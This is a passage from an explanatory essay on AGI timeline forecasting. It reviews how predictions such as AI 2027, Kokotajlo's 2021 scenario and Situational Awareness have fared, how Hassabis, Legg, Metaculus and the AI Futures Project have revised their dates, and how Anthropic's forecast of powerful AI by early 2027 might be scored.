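On the last point, the AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. After seeing the study, the group thought the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was in early 2025.

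So the inputs to AI research were easier to predict than its results, and nobody could accurately measure the quantity that mattered most to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, whereas the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. They graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its result, so others can redo the calculation. Progress on benchmarks can also stay on schedule while progress on useful work falls behind. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than *AI 2027* projected.

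Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the main reason people paid attention to *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right about the next few years. Where he got dates wrong, events came sooner than he predicted. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also helped write *AI 2027*. There is also a selection effect, because when many people write scenarios, the one whose scenario happens to come true becomes famous.

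Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is a purer test of reasoning from effort. It counted orders of magnitude of effective compute to argue for AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little to do with compute.

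### How new systems move the dates

Forecasters' dates have moved both earlier and later since early 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, would also make them better at messier work. As 2025 went on, it became clear that models were improving less at messier work than at mathematics and code, and enthusiasm for early dates faded.

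Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. Tom's Guide reports that Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years when asked in December 2025, around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and in two to three years in October. In ten months, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. He gave progress with AI agents as part of the reason. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact path is uncertain, though his estimate clearly moved earlier.

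Legg has changed his forecast less. Inc. Russia reports that in November he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, amid a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that had passed its main independent technical checks by 27 November, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised it. His change corresponds to evidence about 1.9 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. That is a modest update for a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but perhaps a reasonable one, since proofs are the kind of work that software can check.

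Forecasts on the site Metaculus had earlier shifted from putting AGI about fifty years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median date for "weakly general AI" has since moved later, to August 2028 as of July 2026. It could have moved later even if forecasters don't think AI has slowed down. The question requires one system to pass a set of specific tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game, so the date slips if nobody runs them. Any median that is only a year or two away will also drift later as months pass without the event.

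The largest recent change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a system that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

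The report was a rare test of a model that combines effort and capability, and the model did badly. On the report's reading of METR, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling in pace (2^0.8 is about 1.7). If AI accounts for only half of the doubling, the figure is 1.4 and the model's error was smaller.

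Other careful forecasters were surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people are now correcting for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that some are overcorrecting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

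### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Weather forecasters learn how much to trust a 70% chance of rain because they find out every day whether it rained. AGI forecasters can't yet do the same, because no date by which serious forecasters thought AGI likely has passed under rules that everyone accepted beforehand.

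The proposed rules differ a great deal. The Decoder reports that Legg would accept an AI that passes tests of all typical human cognitive tasks if teams with full access to it then search for months without finding a weak point. Hassabis suggests training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The Forecasting Research Institute will decide by a vote of its panel. One system could easily satisfy some of these rules and fail others, so people with incompatible forecasts could all claim to have been right.

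Some forecasters also have reasons to prefer one answer. Companies that say AGI is close may find it easier to attract money and staff. Hassabis has acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he chose some of his more urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI seriously. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and its case is stronger if the danger is near. But forecasts don't always match the forecaster's interests. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and has argued for some of the later dates.

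The next prominent forecast to come due is Anthropic's. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least equal to a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the forecast as failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of three things: run AI research without human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a given company in most fields, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

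In late 2025, Redwood Research gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mostly because of METR's time-horizon trend. That trend implied horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both in spring 2026, so the 6% estimate relied on a trend that proved too slow. But being eight months ahead of the trend isn't enough to put Anthropic's forecast on course. Redwood estimated that for this, by September 2026 AI should be completing most engineering tasks that take a company's own engineers many months. Naam estimates that the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at 80% success, is still only minutes.

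Anthropic never said what probability it meant by "expect". If we take it to mean 50%, as the post does, failure would be about 1.9 times as likely on Redwood's estimate as on Anthropic's (0.94 ÷ 0.50), so a failure is weak evidence for Redwood's way of forecasting. Success would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's estimate as on Redwood's (0.50 ÷ 0.06).
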